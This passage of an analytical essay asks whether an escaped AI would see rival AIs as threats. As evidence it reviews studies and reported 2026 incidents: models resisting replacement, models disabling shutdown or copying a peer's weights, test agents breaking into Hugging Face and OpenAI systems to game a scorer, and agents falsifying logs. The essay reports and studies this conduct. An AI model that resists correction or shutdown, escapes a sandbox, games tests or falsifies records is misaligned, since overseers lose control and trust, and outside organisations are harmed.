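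This is better evidence than Payne's that fear of being attacked can lead a model to attack, because the game has no declining empire or unpredictable leader. It also suggests that slow communication between stars could be dangerous. But language models learn from human writing, which includes much about arms races and first strikes, so an AI trained differently might not reason this way.

### Models facing replacement

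A more direct test of the first premise is to tell a model that a successor is ready. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its current AI with one that scored slightly better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the successor. The researchers counted how often a model argued for keeping the current system when it played that role, and for switching when it played the successor.

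This pattern appeared in 3.5% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Thirteen of the 23 models showed it in more than 40% of scenarios. A model that answered at random would show the pattern 25% of the time, but it would also argue against itself in both roles 25% of the time, and the researchers found that models almost never did that.

The models might have been arguing for whichever side they were given. To check this, the researchers also had models compare two systems from an outsider's position. The outsider's verdicts mostly matched the newcomer's, so most of the bias came from the system about to be replaced.

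The researchers then changed the instructions given to two versions of Qwen3-30B. The table shows how often each version favoured itself in both roles.

| Added instruction | Standard version | Reasoning version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77% | 33% |
| The company will also ask a competitor and compare answers | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

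Mentioning a competitor made the standard version slightly more defensive, and describing the successor as a further-trained version of itself made it less defensive. The reasoning version's results varied so much between runs that its small rise in the second row could easily be due to chance.

Real product names had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to make way for Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%. If an escaped AI reacted the same way, it might be less wary of a successor descended from itself than of an unrelated AI. The origin system might well build such a successor from the escaped AI's code. But nobody has tested how a model treats a descendant that is hunting it.

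Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores. So not every capable model resists being replaced, and training seems able to remove this resistance. Some of the resistance may also be hidden. When the researchers told the reasoning version of Qwen that it was in an evaluation, its rate of resistance fell from 33% to 20%.

This evidence all concerns advice about a software upgrade, and arguing to stay installed is much milder than attacking a rival. Stronger forms of resistance are harder to interpret. Migliarini and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which agents resisted shutdown. They also cite a reply from two other researchers that conflicting instructions, rather than a wish to survive, might have caused the resistance.

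AI models can also show something close to loyalty to other AIs. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that conflicted with another AI's survival. Nobody told the models to protect that AI, and they knew only about their past dealings with it. All eight still sometimes acted against their instructions in order to save it, for example by disabling a shutdown process or trying to copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They did this more often for AIs that had cooperated with them, at rates of up to 99%, but also did it for AIs they recognised as uncooperative.

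According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may be imitating the way humans protect each other, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Either explanation would weaken the premise that an AI automatically sees another AI as a threat. But the system an AI escaped from wouldn't necessarily be safer, because an escaped AI that felt loyal to the AIs it left behind might side with them against the humans who controlled them.

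### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

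Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had been trying to do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They already had the hidden text, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got it and hoped to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so they gained nothing from the attack.

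The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 aimed to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66, more broadly, to get passwords or shared computing systems. These counts are rough, because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the reasoning and the investigators didn't have time to check its work in detail. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model.

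The agents also attacked their developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and fully controlled one research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI blames cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. None of these is a wish to harm the company or to stop it from building a successor. The agents could attack OpenAI without seeing it as an enemy, because its computers were nearby and useful. An AI at another star would no longer have that reason to attack, because those computers would be far away.

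Nate Soares argues in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the incidents are an early sign of something worse. He says they show agents' willingness to "grab useful resources", and that energy or computing power might be next. The broader interest that 66 agents showed in passwords and systems supports his view. So does the fact that the incidents began with the small aim of passing a test, which fits Omohundro and Bostrom's argument about modest aims.

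But the agents were seeking those resources for the test. One agent, which coordinated hundreds of others, stopped focusing on Hugging Face when it found no link between the company's systems and its task. This looks more like the indifference Soares describes elsewhere than a plan for the future.

OpenAI describes agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might help the group, which some of them called a "swarm". Others risked or gave up their own chance of success, and some ended their own runs, so that the rest could learn something. That counts against the idea that an AI will always put its own survival first. Although about 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, a few refused to join in, and others got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop.

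After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had instructed the models to attack a fictional target and told them that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

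The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and all three victims were outside the company. But the models had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems from where they were working, so the lack of attacks on Anthropic is only weak evidence about whether they would have attacked it given the chance.

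### From a test environment to another star

As far as anyone knows, none of these systems could have survived for long on its own. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR judged that the abilities it had seen fell well short of what an agent would need to keep a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down.

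That judgement predates the July break-ins, and part of the list is already out of date. The list includes no case of agents effectively erasing evidence from the records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues studied such records and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. Even so, hacking for a few days on someone else's computers is a far smaller feat than building an industry out of asteroids.

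A model's behaviour also depends on how people set it up. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. An escaped AI would have no such setup unless it chose to keep one, so it might behave more like the models tested without safeguards.

The first premise has more support than the second. Many models favour themselves over a successor, and some will strike first in a game if they expect an attack. But models differ too much for anyone to predict from these results how a particular escaped AI would treat a rival. The evidence on loyalty between AIs also weakens the assumption that two AIs would be enemies.

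These experiments and incidents give little support to the second premise. Present models sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them, such as protecting another AI, and sometimes go to extreme lengths for a small aim, but none has revealed an aim that extends over decades or beyond the situation at hand. This isn't strong evidence that models lack such aims, because a model that wanted the whole galaxy would have as much reason to pass a test as one that wanted only a good score, and the two would be hard to tell apart in a test that lasts a few days.

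No experiment has tested whether an AI's aims would survive centuries of copying and redesign, or whether it would value stars it might not reach for thousands of years. Payne's deadlines were at most a few dozen turns away. A model that becomes more aggressive as the last turn approaches may behave differently when its weapons need decades to arrive.
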